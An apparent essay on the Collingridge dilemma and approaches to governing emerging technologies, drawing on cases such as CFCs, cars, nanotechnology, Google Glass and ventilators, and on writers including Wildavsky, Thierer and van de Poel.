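Grundmann, in *The role of expertise in governance processes*, offers some evidence by comparing two environmental disputes. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs, gases then common in spray cans, could damage the ozone layer. One of them, Sherwood Rowland, campaigned for controls, while manufacturers demanded proof. James Lovelock, a scientist who had at first opposed controls, later told Grundmann that without Rowland's campaigning, politicians and the public would probably never have taken the issue seriously. Governments set up a climate change panel in 1988 to produce one authoritative assessment, partly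 to avoid a repeat of the competing reports in the ozone dispute. Grundmann concludes that open advocacy was arguably more effective. The search for consensus pushed some dissenting views to the margins and encouraged the belief that governments need scientific certainty before they act.

Two cases can't establish much, especially when they differ in so many ways. Economies depend far more on fossil fuels than they did on CFCs, and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, which no model had predicted, gave the campaigners dramatic support. Grundmann also says that scientists who take sides in public have to work hard to keep their scientific credibility. Still, the ozone dispute shows that scientists can campaign openly without wrecking the science or the policy.

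### Would strict criteria stop new technology?

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt object that Collingridge's criteria could end the development of new technology if people took them seriously. Railways and electricity grids needed large commitments before they were much use to anyone. A society that insisted every decision be cheap and quick to correct might not have approved either.

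Collingridge invited this reading with his strong rule against decisions that societies can't take in small steps. But most of his terms describe matters of degree, so people can use them to rank options, and the most correctable option may still be a new technology. Refusing everything new would also do badly by his own standards, because a society would keep its existing technologies, many of them entrenched, and would have fewer alternatives when one failed.

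Croy's milder rule is that at least some of the options under development should always be corrigible. A country could then build a large reactor, provided it also maintained other ways of producing electricity. This avoids the objection but gives up some protection, because the reactor remains as hard to correct as before.

Croy also argues that knowing mistakes will happen doesn't justify paying a lot to prepare for them, since they may be rare or trivial. The invented example supports this, because the sensible choice changed when the price of a small plant rose above 133. Collingridge can reply that people know something from similar past decisions about how large mistakes might be, as they do with large dams. But this is a kind of forecasting, and he relies on it more than his attacks on prediction suggest. Economists have built probability-based models to work out how much reversibility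 is worth.

Keeping options open is also more complicated than it sounds. Croy argues that every decision closes some options and opens others, so a planner can't meaningfully count them to maximise their number. People want to keep the *useful* options, and they have to predict which those will be. Croy is right about the number of options, but a planner can often ask a narrower question, such as which other ways of producing electricity will still exist in twenty years if the large plant goes ahead.

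de Jong raises a related problem for designers, who need some foresight about what may go wrong to know which parts of a technology to make adjustable. Someone designing an adjustable car in 1908 might have made the seats removable and given no thought to the fuel. The difficulty is smaller for remedies that don't depend on a particular fault, such as building in small units or expanding slowly. de Jong's other example is harder to answer. A large quantum computer could undermine the methods that now keep digital information secure, and this threat comes from what the machine is able to do, so making it more adaptable would not fully remove it. Where the first serious mistake may be the one that matters, a policy of finding and correcting mistakes offers little protection.

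### Small steps and urgent change

Genus and Stirling raise a different objection. Climate change seems to call for fast changes across whole economies, while Collingridge recommended small steps. Their partial reply is that many small steps can add up to a radical change, but they concede that "the tension still remains".

Part of the tension comes from assuming that small steps are slow. Solar panels come in small units, and builders can put up a solar farm much faster than a large nuclear plant. A country in a hurry may therefore do well with the kind of technology Collingridge preferred. Small steps work less well for the long power lines that connect new sources of electricity to cities, because a half-built line is useless.

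Waiting can also be a harmful mistake. Croy argues that for urgent goals, such as winning the race to the moon or finding a cure for AIDS, a less flexible approach can be just as reasonable, or more so. Planners can allow for this in Collingridge's measures by counting the harm done while they wait as part of the harm an error causes. They then have to estimate that harm, which again requires forecasting.

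Collingridge's advice is mostly about how to avoid becoming dependent on a technology that is hard to change. It is less useful for dealing with climate change in a country that already depends on coal and oil. He wanted people to keep scrutinising such technologies, but it is already well known that burning coal warms the climate. Such a country needs a way to overcome the interests that have formed around the old technology, and Collingridge offers little help with that.

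### Who does the steering?

Collingridge describes steering as if one person were at the controls, but people in a society disagree about where to go, and some have no say. Critics such as Johnston (1984) accused him of separating technology too sharply from society. He replied in 1985 that the story of a technology "obviously involves its social and institutional aspects as well".

Genus and Stirling find Collingridge's answer somewhat defensive, though they accept that he cared about people who were left out of decisions. They object that he mostly analysed cases in which these people were missing, and did not explain how to work out in advance whom a technology will affect, how to bring those people into the decision, or how to make sure that they have any influence on it.

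This gap is serious because the rest of his answer depends on filling it. Experts can find errors by criticising one another only if somebody can pay them, and a poor neighbourhood beside a lead smelter may have no expert. A veto helps only the groups that hold one. People also disagree about what counts as an error. The owners of a plant may regard it as a success while the families living downwind do not. Genus and Stirling add that later writers, including those on responsible innovation, still struggle with the same problem.

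### A famous dilemma and a little-read answer

Parson's *Social Control of Technological Risks* calls the dilemma a "perennial reference point" for later studies of technology. Collingridge's answer has had much less attention. Genus and Stirling found that the more detailed accounts of responsible innovation do mention corrigibility, and a version of it is now called "responsiveness", meaning the capacity to change direction as values and circumstances change. But his work on competition between firms, the dogmatism of experts and the drawbacks of large scale hardly appears.

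Genus and Stirling based this on a critical reading of one field and did not systematically count citations. They also wanted to revive Collingridge's ideas. Readers elsewhere may have treated him better. Liebert and Schmidt recall an intense German debate in the 1980s about whether nuclear energy and genetically modified food were reversible, and they consider his criteria highly relevant to technology assessment.

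Genus and Stirling note that writers on responsible innovation cite Collingridge especially when discussing the lack of early information, and often propose involving more people and disciplines earlier to address it. That may be worthwhile, but Collingridge thought the lack of early information was the half of the dilemma that people were least likely to overcome.

Short summaries of his answer can also leave out the part about technology. *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, for example, describes it as a call for "proactive governance mechanisms that adapt to new evidence". Collingridge wanted institutions that adapt, but he also wanted them to choose technologies that leave room for adapting. A regulator could revise its rules every month and still have no cheap way to correct a large plant that had already cost 1,000.

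## Learning more before a technology is deployed

Even correctable decisions depend on some foresight, and many researchers in technology assessment have worked directly on the information problem. Their best argument is that changes are much easier to make while a technology is still on paper. An engineer can change a drawing in an afternoon, but changing a factory takes years. Forecasts can therefore be incomplete and mostly wrong and still be very useful if they help people catch a few problems at that stage.

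### Three assumptions behind the dilemma

In *Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience*, Liebert and Schmidt question the view of innovation behind the dilemma. On their reading, Collingridge assumed that a technology moves in sequence from research to development to the market, which is why it has an early stage and a late one. He also assumed that the knowledge people need is a forecast of consequences, and that control comes from outside, from politicians who approve or forbid. Liebert and Schmidt compare this to how an engineer observes a machine tool, predicts its behavior and adjusts it without being part of it.

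They doubt all three. Later stages of innovation feed back into earlier ones, so the stages are hard to separate. Researchers are inside the process and can redirect it long before a parliament notices. As for knowledge, the funders and scientists behind purpose-driven research, or "technoscience", have to state what they hope to make, and judging that purpose doesn't require a forecast.

Examining a technology's purpose works best where the harm would come from the technology doing what its makers want. People can argue about a new weapon or surveillance system as soon as someone applies for a grant to develop it. This approach works much less well for side effects. CFCs did what their makers wanted, and a committee that examined that purpose would not have discovered the damage to the ozone layer. Liebert and Schmidt themselves don't believe anyone can eliminate the dilemma completely.

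### Bringing outsiders into the design

In traditional technology assessment, experts advised governments on technologies that engineers had already designed. In *Towards New Forms of Participatory Technology Development*, Schot (2001) judges that the experts' work was ineffective at predicting social responses and unexpected consequences.

*Constructive technology assessment*, which developed largely in the Netherlands, makes assessment part of the design process. In *The past and future of constructive technology assessment*, Schot and Rip describe this as a shift from assessing impacts to broadening design. They say technology assessment aims to reduce "the human costs of trial and error learning", a phrase Kuhlmann quotes in *Constructive Technology Assessment*.

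In outline, an exercise goes like this:

1. An organiser, such as a technology assessment agency, brings developers together with likely users, regulators and people whom the technology may affect.
2. The participants spell out how they imagine people will use the technology, and what they want or fear from it.
3. They negotiate over the design with those expectations in the open.
4. The developers revise the design, and the group meets again as development continues, because new effects will keep turning up.

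Schot contrasts this with the "clinics" at which carmakers invite drivers to try a new model and fill in a questionnaire. The questions are about comfort, speed and acceleration, so drivers seem to want more of all three. Nobody asks them whether they would rather get to work some other way. Consulting people isn't enough either. In 1995 residents of Groningen held four workshops on the city's traffic and produced several feasible ideas, but the engineers who designed the traffic system weren't there, so the two groups never had to deal with each other's problems.

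The best-documented exercise that Schot describes concerned meat substitutes. It was part of a Dutch government programme on sustainable technology that began in 1993, and its backers included several ministries, Unilever and the biotechnology firm Gist Brocades. They wanted to know whether new protein foods could replace meat and so relieve pressure on the environment. Representatives of universities, food companies, supermarkets, consumers and environmental groups met three times. They agreed on minimum standards for the new foods and described the likely market. The developers learned during the exercise that they had neglected taste and texture, and they redirected their research accordingly. Several firms and universities also started new research programmes.

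So the exercise changed a technology early and cheaply. But the participants had discovered that people might not want to eat the product, which a food company has every reason to find out for itself, rather than a harm that nobody had thought of. Schot also reports that they never discussed what people value in food and treated eating habits as largely fixed. The later research did not adopt the method. Users and citizens took no part in most of the programme's other projects, partly because the managers were under pressure to produce options that would attract business funding.

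A larger Dutch experiment had a similarly mixed result. In 1996 the government set aside a year for open debate on whether the port of Rotterdam needed to expand. It then decided to build the new harbour, but ordered studies of some of the consequences and of ways to move polluting activities elsewhere. Schot believes it would never have ordered these studies without the debate. Of the participants who answered a survey, 71% said citizens had little influence on the outcome.

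Schot does not expect anyone to predict all of a technology's effects. He advises developers to keep designs flexible enough to change later. His example is a waste disposal site designed to allow changes that would reduce risk. Constructive assessment therefore uses Collingridge's remedy of flexibility as well as offering an alternative to it.

### Assessment inside the laboratory

Guston and Sarewitz (2002), in *Real-time technology assessment*, wanted social scientists to work alongside natural scientists from the outset. Their example was nanotechnology, the design of materials and devices at the scale of atoms. The United States was spending more than $400 million on it in 2001, on the promise of sweeping benefits, while the computer entrepreneur Bill Joy was warning of machines that copied themselves out of control. Guston and Sarewitz proposed four activities, all running at the same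 time as the research:

- Social scientists study how people responded to comparable technologies. For artificial cells, they might look at organ transplants and at genetically modified crops.
- They map who is doing which research, using publications and interviews, to see where a change of direction is still possible.
- They follow media coverage and public attitudes, to pick up worries early.
- They bring scientists and members of the public together to work through scenarios and discuss which outcomes to encourage or avoid.

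One example involves artificial zeolites, tiny porous crystals that might one day float through dirty air and trap pollutants. People would probably worry about breathing them in. Researchers who heard this concern early could work on a version that stays inside a filter, before anyone had built a business around the floating kind. But the method only picks up dangers that someone can already imagine, and inhaling the crystals is an obvious one.

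Guston and Sarewitz wanted their approach to be testable. The assessors write down a scenario for where the research is heading, and scientists and lay people then discuss it and develop alternatives. If the technology ends up closer to one of the alternatives than to the original scenario, the assessors record this as evidence that the discussions had an influence. That evidence would be weak, because the scientists might have changed direction anyway. A convincing test would need similar laboratories without such discussions for comparison. Guston and Sarewitz also expected that it would be hard to recruit the public, since people usually become concerned about a technology only after it has reached the market.

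According to Smolka and Fisher, in *Technology assessment in science and engineering*, a 2003 American law required research on the social effects of nanotechnology to be part of the technical work, and in 2005 the National Science Foundation gave Arizona State University $6 million for real-time assessment. Fisher, who had worked inside an engineering laboratory, developed a related method called socio-technical integration research. A social scientist joins a laboratory, typically for twelve weeks, and regularly asks the researchers what they are working on, why they chose that approach, what else they could do and whom the work might affect. Researchers have tried this method in 30 coordinated studies in different countries and fields.

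Smolka and Fisher describe such work as "midstream", meaning that it comes after governments have decided what to fund and before products reach the market. They see it as a way to avoid both halves of the dilemma. It helps with the power problem, because a researcher at the bench can switch to a less toxic solvent right away. It helps less with the information problem, because observing every choice in a laboratory doesn't show what will happen when a hundred million people use the result.

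### Responsible innovation

Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten (2013) combined many of these ideas in *Developing a framework for responsible innovation*. Their framework has four dimensions:

| Dimension | What researchers and funders do |
|---|---|
| Anticipation | Ask "what if?" about intended and unintended effects |
| Reflexivity | Examine their own purposes and assumptions |
| Inclusion | Bring in members of the public and other outsiders |
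| Responsiveness | Change direction in the light of what they learn |

The framework was developed alongside a British project on cooling the climate. In 2011 the project's engineers planned to pump water up a one-kilometre hose to a tethered balloon, to test equipment that might someday spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The funders first asked an independent panel to review the plan. The panel was satisfied about safety and the law, but wanted more work on the project's wider implications and on public opinion. The funders postponed the trial. In 2012 the project's leader called it off, citing a dispute over a patent application and the lack of rules for this kind of research.

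Spraying a little water would have harmed nobody, so an ordinary safety review would have let the trial go ahead. The panel could ask where the research was leading, as Liebert and Schmidt recommend, and the funders could act on the answer because they controlled the money. Responsiveness is the hardest of the four dimensions to achieve without that kind of power, because a company can hold workshops on the future of its product for a year and then launch it unchanged.

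Genus and Stirling worry that responsible innovation can be reduced to discussing how to carry out a plan, when the more important question is which plan to choose. Political support for responsible research and innovation (RRI) has also fluctuated. The European Union made it a theme of its main research programme from 2014 to 2020, but Smolka and Fisher recall that by late 2017 people were talking about "the end of RRI". Interest has since revived.

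### Experiments in simulated futures

*The Science Fiction Science Method*, by the behavioural scientists Iyad Rahwan, Azim Shariff and Jean-François Bonnefon, argues for studying future technologies through experiments, which produce data rather than the opinions that workshops produce. Researchers describe or simulate a technology that does not yet exist, assign people to different versions of it, and measure what they choose and do. Because only the version differs between the groups, the researchers can attribute differences in behaviour to it. They may present the technology as a written description, a mock app, a virtual-reality scene or a robot controlled by a hidden person.

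Their own work on driverless cars is the leading example. From 2016 they asked people which road users such a car should spare when it can't avoid a crash. As citizens, people wanted cars that saved as many lives as possible, but as buyers they wanted cars that put the passengers first. Lawmakers benefit from knowing this before they pass a law, since a rule that most voters support might put them off buying the cars. A later online version, the Moral Machine, collected over 40 million decisions from around the world and found differences between cultures. The research informed policy recommendations and later legislation when nobody could yet buy a fully driverless car.

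In another set of experiments, people cooperated less with a well-meaning machine that acted on its own than with a person, because they thought it acceptable to exploit the machine. When researchers began this work, few people had dealt with such a machine outside a laboratory, but many now do so every day.

The results may not carry over to the real future. Participants may misjudge how they would behave, as people often do even in familiar situations. The technology may also turn out differently. About twenty years ago, surveys asked people how they would feel about using nanotechnology to improve their mental abilities, but nanotechnology developed in other directions. Society may change too. The Covid-19 pandemic made people more willing to accept care robots, and a technology can itself change the values people use to judge it. Better simulations mainly help participants imagine how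 they would behave. *The Science Fiction Science Method* acknowledges that it remains to be seen how successful these attempts can be.

Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon therefore recommend technologies that already exist at least as a small prototype, effects that appear quickly, and changes of moderate size. Text messaging and credit cards would have been good subjects. For AI, they suggest studying narrower applications, such as medical triage, and avoiding scenarios in which everything changes at once. (The tests that developers run on AI models before release are another way to learn early, though many of them measure what a model can do.)

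This is sensible advice, but it leaves out much of what made the car hard to control. A researcher in 1908 could have built a convincing simulation of driving and learned whether people enjoyed it, how fast they went and how they treated pedestrians. The simulation could not have shown the growth of the suburbs, which took decades, because no experiment lasts that long. The driverless-car studies also reveal little about how the cars might change commuting or land use, which the three researchers agree is difficult to study this way. The method works least well for large, slow changes, which are the ones that tend to become entrenched.

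### How good are technology forecasts?

Early learning can solve the information problem only if people can forecast reasonably well. Several researchers have scored old forecasts for accuracy.

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed one hundred technical innovations that they considered very likely by the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel judge the results. Fewer than half of the innovations had arrived in time, but about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communications were correct, which Albright attributed to steady trends in falling cost and rising performance. Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-term forecasts of military technologies for a 20–30 year horizon*, found that forecasts from the 1990s about the year 2020 were quite accurate overall. They saw a similar pattern, with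 accuracy differing markedly between information technology and technologies with mainly physical effects.

In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine features of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Short-range forecasts were more accurate than long-range ones. Experts were best at predicting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods gave the most accurate predictions of when.

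This record is better than one might expect from Collingridge's attacks on prediction, but it mostly covers whether technologies arrived, while the dilemma is about their effects on people afterwards. Kahn and Wiener's list included the possibility of two-way pocket phones. That was an impressive guess, but a government that believed it in 1967 would have learned nothing from it about how phones would affect taxi firms or teenagers' sleep.

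Ithiel de Sola Pool's *Forecasting the Telephone* (1983) is a rare study of the harder kind of forecast, which predicts how a technology will affect society. Pool collected predictions made from 1876 to 1940 about the telephone's social effects and compared them with what happened. Some were good, and the best tended to come from people who understood both the technology and its market. This gives some support to the idea that people can learn about a technology's effects early. But people with inside knowledge could still be wrong. According to Schot, early telephone companies sold the telephone as a practical tool for business and the household, and tried to discourage customers from using it to chat. They took some time to realise that chatting was a large part of their market.

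Evidence from one technology can't show how well people foresee social effects in general, and the studies that scored forecasts of technologies' arrival didn't test this. Those studies do support the view that a government can often get a fair idea of which technologies are coming over the next few years, particularly in computing, and can use it to decide which ones to examine. The government has much less reason to trust a detailed account of the harm those technologies will do.

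### Nordmann's objection

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks some of this looking ahead does harm. *If and Then: A Critique of Speculative NanoEthics* (2007) describes a common mistake in arguments about new technology. Someone begins by saying that if nanotechnology ever lets people improve their memories, society will face a hard choice about who gets the treatment. By the end of the discussion, people have dropped the "if" and are debating the choice as though society will have to make it. Nordmann argued that ethical concern is scarce, and that attending to an imagined future leaves less time for problems that already exist.

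The old nanotechnology surveys illustrate what Nordmann feared. Researchers asked the public about improving human minds while the industry was working on other things.

Rebecca Roache replied in *Ethics, Speculation, and Values* (2008) that people should direct their attention wherever it would do the most good, rather than worry about how much they are speculating. That might mean considering an unlikely event if enough depends on it. She is right that improbable dangers can deserve attention, but her test is difficult to apply to a new technology because people have little idea how likely or how serious its dangers are.

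Supporters of responsible innovation usually reply that anticipation means "exploring possibilities (not making predictions)", a phrase Genus and Stirling cite. This avoids Nordmann's slide if people stick to it, but it doesn't entirely remove the need to predict. A workshop has time for perhaps five of the thousands of possible scenarios, and whoever picks them must judge which are plausible or important.

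Guston and Sarewitz offer a more practical version of the reply: people can prepare without a prediction. Building codes and emergency plans greatly reduce hurricane damage, even though nobody can say far in advance when a hurricane will strike. The comparison is helpful, but people already know what hurricanes do to houses. With a new technology, they may not know what kind of damage to prepare for.

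Nordmann has since suggested a better use for imagined futures. According to Genus and Stirling, he thinks responsible innovation should look for alternative scenarios and technical options and give up on comprehensive knowledge of the future. By that standard, a scenario about leaded petrol could have been useful in the 1920s even if it was wrong about the health effects, as long as it prompted someone to keep working on another fuel.

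## Learning about harms through use

Some effects of a technology, such as the growth of suburbs around the car, appear only after many people have used it for years. Two groups of writers conclude that societies have to learn about such effects mainly from use. Supporters of free innovation want few limits beforehand because they expect people to find and fix most problems as they come up. The other group, mostly philosophers of technology, regards the launch of a new product as an experiment on the public and wants it to meet conditions like those for medical research.

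### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

In *Searching for Safety* (1988), the American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky compared two ways of dealing with danger. *Anticipation* means predicting and preventing dangers, usually through central regulation. *Resilience* is the capacity to recover after something goes wrong and to cope better next time. Wildavsky accepted that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, but he thought resilience was usually the better strategy.

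He was arguing against a rule he called "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything new without a guarantee that it will do no harm. He had already attacked it in *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter to *American Scientist* that he dated four days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that people who must know how things will turn out before they act can't do anything new. The steam engine would have failed such a test, since the first models of a machine are rarely reliable. Later models are safer because people used the early ones and found the faults.

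The sociologist James Short reviewed the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990). Taken together, the letter and the review give an argument that runs roughly like this:

1. Nobody can be certain in advance what a new technology will do.
2. The same things usually bring both safety and danger, so a ban that prevents a technology's harms also prevents whatever protection it would have given.
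3. The harms that people can imagine are endless compared with the ones that occur. Guarding against all of them uses up the money and skill that people need when something unexpected happens.
4. A society as a whole stays safe because parts of it take risks, fail and adapt.
5. So people should usually be free to try new things in "small doses" and correct the mistakes.

Wildavsky called step 4 the rule of sacrifice. In a market, for example, individual firms go bankrupt while the industry learns which products work. But, as Short stresses, the rule holds only if the parts fail independently. A backup pump is no use if the same flood stops both it and the main pump.

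Wildavsky preferred anticipation where people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. For example, if a town floods every spring and its residents know how to build a levee, they should build one. Where people lack either kind of knowledge, as they usually do with a new technology, he recommended relying more on resilience.

Wildavsky's historical evidence is weaker. He reasoned that society keeps getting safer even though new hazards keep arriving, so the safety that new things bring must outweigh their dangers. But according to Short, many "new" hazards are only newly discovered, and governments that monitored public health deserve some of the credit for lower death rates. Trial and error combined with regulation could have lowered death rates, so the trend doesn't show that regulation was unnecessary. Wildavsky also pointed out that rich countries are healthier than poor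 ones and cope better with catastrophes. But rich countries also have more science and better public services, which may explain the difference.

### How far Wildavsky and Collingridge agree

Collingridge and Wildavsky both distrusted forecasts, and both modelled good decisions on science, where knowledge grows as people reject theories that fail. Both also wanted variety. Wildavsky advised the United States in 1979 not to rely on any single source of energy, and said he would want to limit nuclear power if it looked likely to dominate the industry. He thought that heavy precaution favours large organisations, because small ones can't afford to rule out every conceivable danger, and that a mistake is more likely to be catastrophic once a few large organisations run everything. Collingridge distrusted large units for similar reasons. In a chapter for the collection *Accident and design*, he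 too treated resilience as the way to cope with deep ignorance, and flexibility and diversity as two ways to achieve it.

Wildavsky and Collingridge differ mainly over what makes errors correctable. Wildavsky trusted competition to correct many of them, and expected nuclear power to lose out if it proved more expensive or more dangerous than its rivals. Collingridge thought competition could narrow the options, and that an entrenched technology can survive long after everyone knows its faults.

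The early car industry is a reasonable test because it had most of what Wildavsky asked for, with many makers, small units and designs that improved quickly. Markets correct errors best when the harm falls on the buyer and the buyer notices it. A buyer whose car kept breaking down could choose another make next time, so makers had good reason to fix unreliable engines. They had much less reason to worry about lead in petrol, because many of the people who breathed the exhaust had never bought a car.

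Short raises a similar point about fairness. Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across a whole society but said little about who gets which. People who may be harmed by others' mistakes are unlikely to find much comfort in a better average. Short also doubts that firms' short-term interests lead them to the kind of trial and error that improves safety. Governments, too, sometimes cut corners and conceal information, which prevents people from learning from the errors they hide.

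### Thierer and permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a policy analyst, has developed Wildavsky's argument into a general rule for new technology called *permissionless innovation*. Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, traces the phrase to Vinton Cerf of Google. The rule lets people experiment with new technologies and business models by default. Governments step in early only if someone makes a compelling case that an invention will do serious harm, and society deals with other problems if they arise.

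Thierer objects that the Collingridge dilemma implicitly offers early control as a solution. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism*, he argues that many scholars of technology favour the precautionary principle but prefer to call it "anticipatory governance" or "upstream governance". One of his examples is the bioethicist Wendell Wallach, who wants more control over how potentially harmful technologies enter society, before they become entrenched. Thierer says such writers rarely specify what a government should do, although he mentions exceptions, such as a proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. He expects people and technology to keep adapting to each other, so that society will "muddle through" as it has before.

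Thierer's complaint fits some of Collingridge's readers better than it fits Collingridge, who doubted that governments could know enough to justify restricting a young technology. Collingridge, too, favored "muddling through," a method he took from Lindblom. But Thierer has a point, because someone must apply Collingridge's rule against technologies that can't grow in small steps before construction starts. This is a kind of early control, though it depends on things people can check, such as a plant's size and construction time, rather than on a forecast of harm.

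Dotson objects that permissionless innovation leaves out half of Wildavsky's advice. Wildavsky wanted errors to be few and small enough for people to learn from them, and reasonable efforts to avoid foreseeable harm. Permitting new technologies by default doesn't limit how large the errors can be. A company that signs up a hundred million users in its first year is running one very large trial rather than sampling the unknown in small doses. Thierer could reply that his exception for serious harm covers the dangerous cases, but it applies only when someone can make a compelling case in advance. The information problem suggests that this will seldom be possible for harms nobody has seen before.

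Dotson also asks who has to adapt. Affluent customers and the owners of technology firms receive much of the benefit, while workers in poorer countries sort through toxic electronic waste.

Wildavsky's argument is still used in debates about AI. AEI (2024), a Washington think tank, cited it against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed. Writers who see AI as a normal technology also give resilience a large role. However, one can value resilience without wanting to permit new technologies by default. In *Resilience*, Marchant and Stevens present it as a new tool for governing emerging technologies, because traditional risk analysis and precaution have both struggled with risks that are hard to predict.

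### Deployment as an experiment on society

The philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of operating it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass, spectacles with a camera and a small screen, was experimental by this definition, while a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Launching an experimental technology is already an experiment on society, because it is likely to have effects that its makers did not foresee, however carefully they tried. People can choose only whether to run the experiment deliberately and responsibly.

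The idea dates from at least 1983, when the engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed that such experiments should require informed consent, as medical ones do. Van de Poel thinks this fails, first because many risks of technology are collective. A person can decide whether to use a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles, but the neighbours of a nuclear reactor share one risk, and requiring everyone's consent would give each of them a veto. Second, the information people would need to give informed consent may not exist yet, whereas doctors running medical trials usually know at least what kinds of effect to expect.

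Van de Poel therefore went back to four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. He matched the articles of three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Helsinki Declaration and the American Common Rule) to these principles, and asked what each requirement would mean for a technology. He arrived at sixteen conditions.

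| Principle | Conditions for a responsible experiment |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain the risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience |
| Doing good | Have reason to expect social benefits; make clear who is responsible for what |
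| Respecting autonomy | Inform the people affected; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let the people affected influence the experiment; let them withdraw |
| Justice | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they benefit; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse any harm or, if that is impossible, compensate for it |

Van de Poel replaces individual consent with collective approval. Because a majority could vote to put all the risk on a minority, he adds the rights to influence the experiment and withdraw from it, and the three conditions on justice. He takes gradual scaling from Popper, flexibility from Collingridge and resilience from Wildavsky. He treats each condition as an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, not as an item on a checklist, and he thinks people should revise the list as they gain experience with it.

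Some of the conditions are hard to meet together, because an experiment small enough to contain may be too small to show the social effects that matter most. If a British government had allowed a thousand cars on the Isle of Wight in 1908 and nowhere else, it would have learned about dust, noise and accidents, but not about the growth of suburbs. Van de Poel's answer is to scale up gradually. At each stage, people can see effects that were too faint to notice at the last one. Stopping also becomes harder at each stage, so the dilemma remains, but people face it in a series of smaller decisions, which is usually better than facing it once.

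Someone who dislikes a sunscreen can easily stop using it, but someone who lives next to a reactor will find it very hard to withdraw from the experiment. A medical trial also has a researcher with a written plan and a duty to record the results, whereas a new technology has no single experimenter. Engineers, companies and governments each do part of the work, and the company selling the product may prefer not to look for harm. Van de Poel therefore wants somebody to be clearly responsible for monitoring the experiment and for stopping it.

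### Can anyone separate a technology from its effects?

Johnston complained in 1984 that Collingridge separated technology too sharply from society. According to Genus and Stirling, Kiran (2012) also read Collingridge as an "externalist", someone who imagines society controlling technology from outside. Collingridge replied to Johnston that he did include institutions. That reply is fair for the power problem, because his idea of entrenchment already covers firms, habits and laws.

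Kiran's objection applies better to the information problem. The dilemma suggests that people can act either before a design has settled or after it has spread. Kiran finds this too simple, because engineers, users and others keep working out what a technology is for while they develop it. There is therefore no finished set of effects for a forecaster to discover at the start. For example, customers turned the telephone into a way to chat.

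This is a better description of how technologies develop, but it makes prediction harder because a forecaster has to guess what users will invent as well as what the machine can do. It also means that people who are still shaping a technology have more chances to redirect it than a simple division into "early" and "late" stages implies. Those chances are unequal. A telephone customer could decide what to talk about but had little say over where the company laid its lines.

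### When a technology changes people's values

Technologies can also change the values people use to judge them. Before mechanical ventilators, hardly anyone had needed to ask whether a person with a beating heart could be dead. Ventilators kept blood and oxygen moving in patients whose brains had permanently stopped working, and in 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors treat such patients as dead.

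The car had a similar effect on ideas about streets. In 1908 many Americans thought city streets were places for people to walk and children to play, and regarded fast motorists as intruders. By the 1930s many more people thought that streets were for cars and that pedestrians should keep out of the way. Anyone investigating in 1935 whether cars had damaged street life would have relied partly on standards that cars had helped to create.

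In *Ethics from Within* (2018), Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek studied this process while it was happening. They examined online discussion of Google Glass, which Google began selling to selected testers in 2013 and stopped selling to consumers in early 2015. They looked at what people meant by "privacy" and found them giving the word new meanings in response to Glass. Kudina and Verbeek call this "morality in the making", and they think that studying it allows a modest kind of anticipation based on evidence.

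Glass would prompt such rethinking because the rule against reading other people's letters gives little guidance about a stranger in a café whose glasses may be filming.

The study is limited evidence of value change. Online commenters are not a representative sample, and few people ever owned the device. Someone who describes a new kind of privacy may be putting an old concern into words for the first time. Because Glass never became common, the discussions show how people began to rethink privacy but not what they would have accepted after living with the device for ten years.

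*Ethics from Within* eases the information problem a little, though it doesn't resolve the dilemma. If people begin to reconsider a value while a product is still in testing, its makers can learn from the discussion and change the design, perhaps by adding a light that shows when the camera is recording. Value change is a third difficulty, separate from the information and power problems. Early on, people know neither the effects nor the standards that later users will apply. By the time they know the effects, the technology has influenced the standards they use to judge them. Even a city that knew all the effects of cars, and could change its streets at no cost, would have to decide whether to use the standards of 1908 or those of 1935.

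Collingridge's method of monitoring depends on recognising errors, so it is vulnerable to this difficulty. The difficulty is smaller for physical harm than for privacy, friendship or the use of public space. People in 1908 would have objected to poisoning children with lead, as people would today. A society can reduce the difficulty by recording what people think before a technology spreads, and by later consulting both people who use it and people who have avoided it.

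The older standard isn't always better. According to van de Poel, the philosopher John Dewey regarded moral principles as hypotheses that people test in new situations. On that view, people may learn something about their values by using a technology, as they arguably did with the ventilator. But they may also have just got used to something bad, and it can be hard to tell which has happened.

### Harms that come late or can't be undone

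Trial and error works badly when a harm takes a long time to appear. Suppose using a car had caused an illness that took ten years to develop. In 1910, American doctors would have seen only the cases caused by car use up to 1900, although there were by then more than fifty times as many cars. For every patient they saw, roughly fifty more would have fallen ill later, even if the government had banned cars that day.

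The number of later cases depends on how much use grows during the delay. If registrations had doubled every five years, there would have been only four times as many cars after ten years, and about three later patients for each one the doctors saw. Gradual scaling therefore gives some protection even against a harm that nobody has imagined. But nobody knows how long the delay will be, and few companies would accept a thirty-year trial. For some technologies, no trial could be long enough. Van de Poel notes that people have more than fifty years' experience of running nuclear plants but very little of storing their waste, which must be stored safely for up to 10,000 years.

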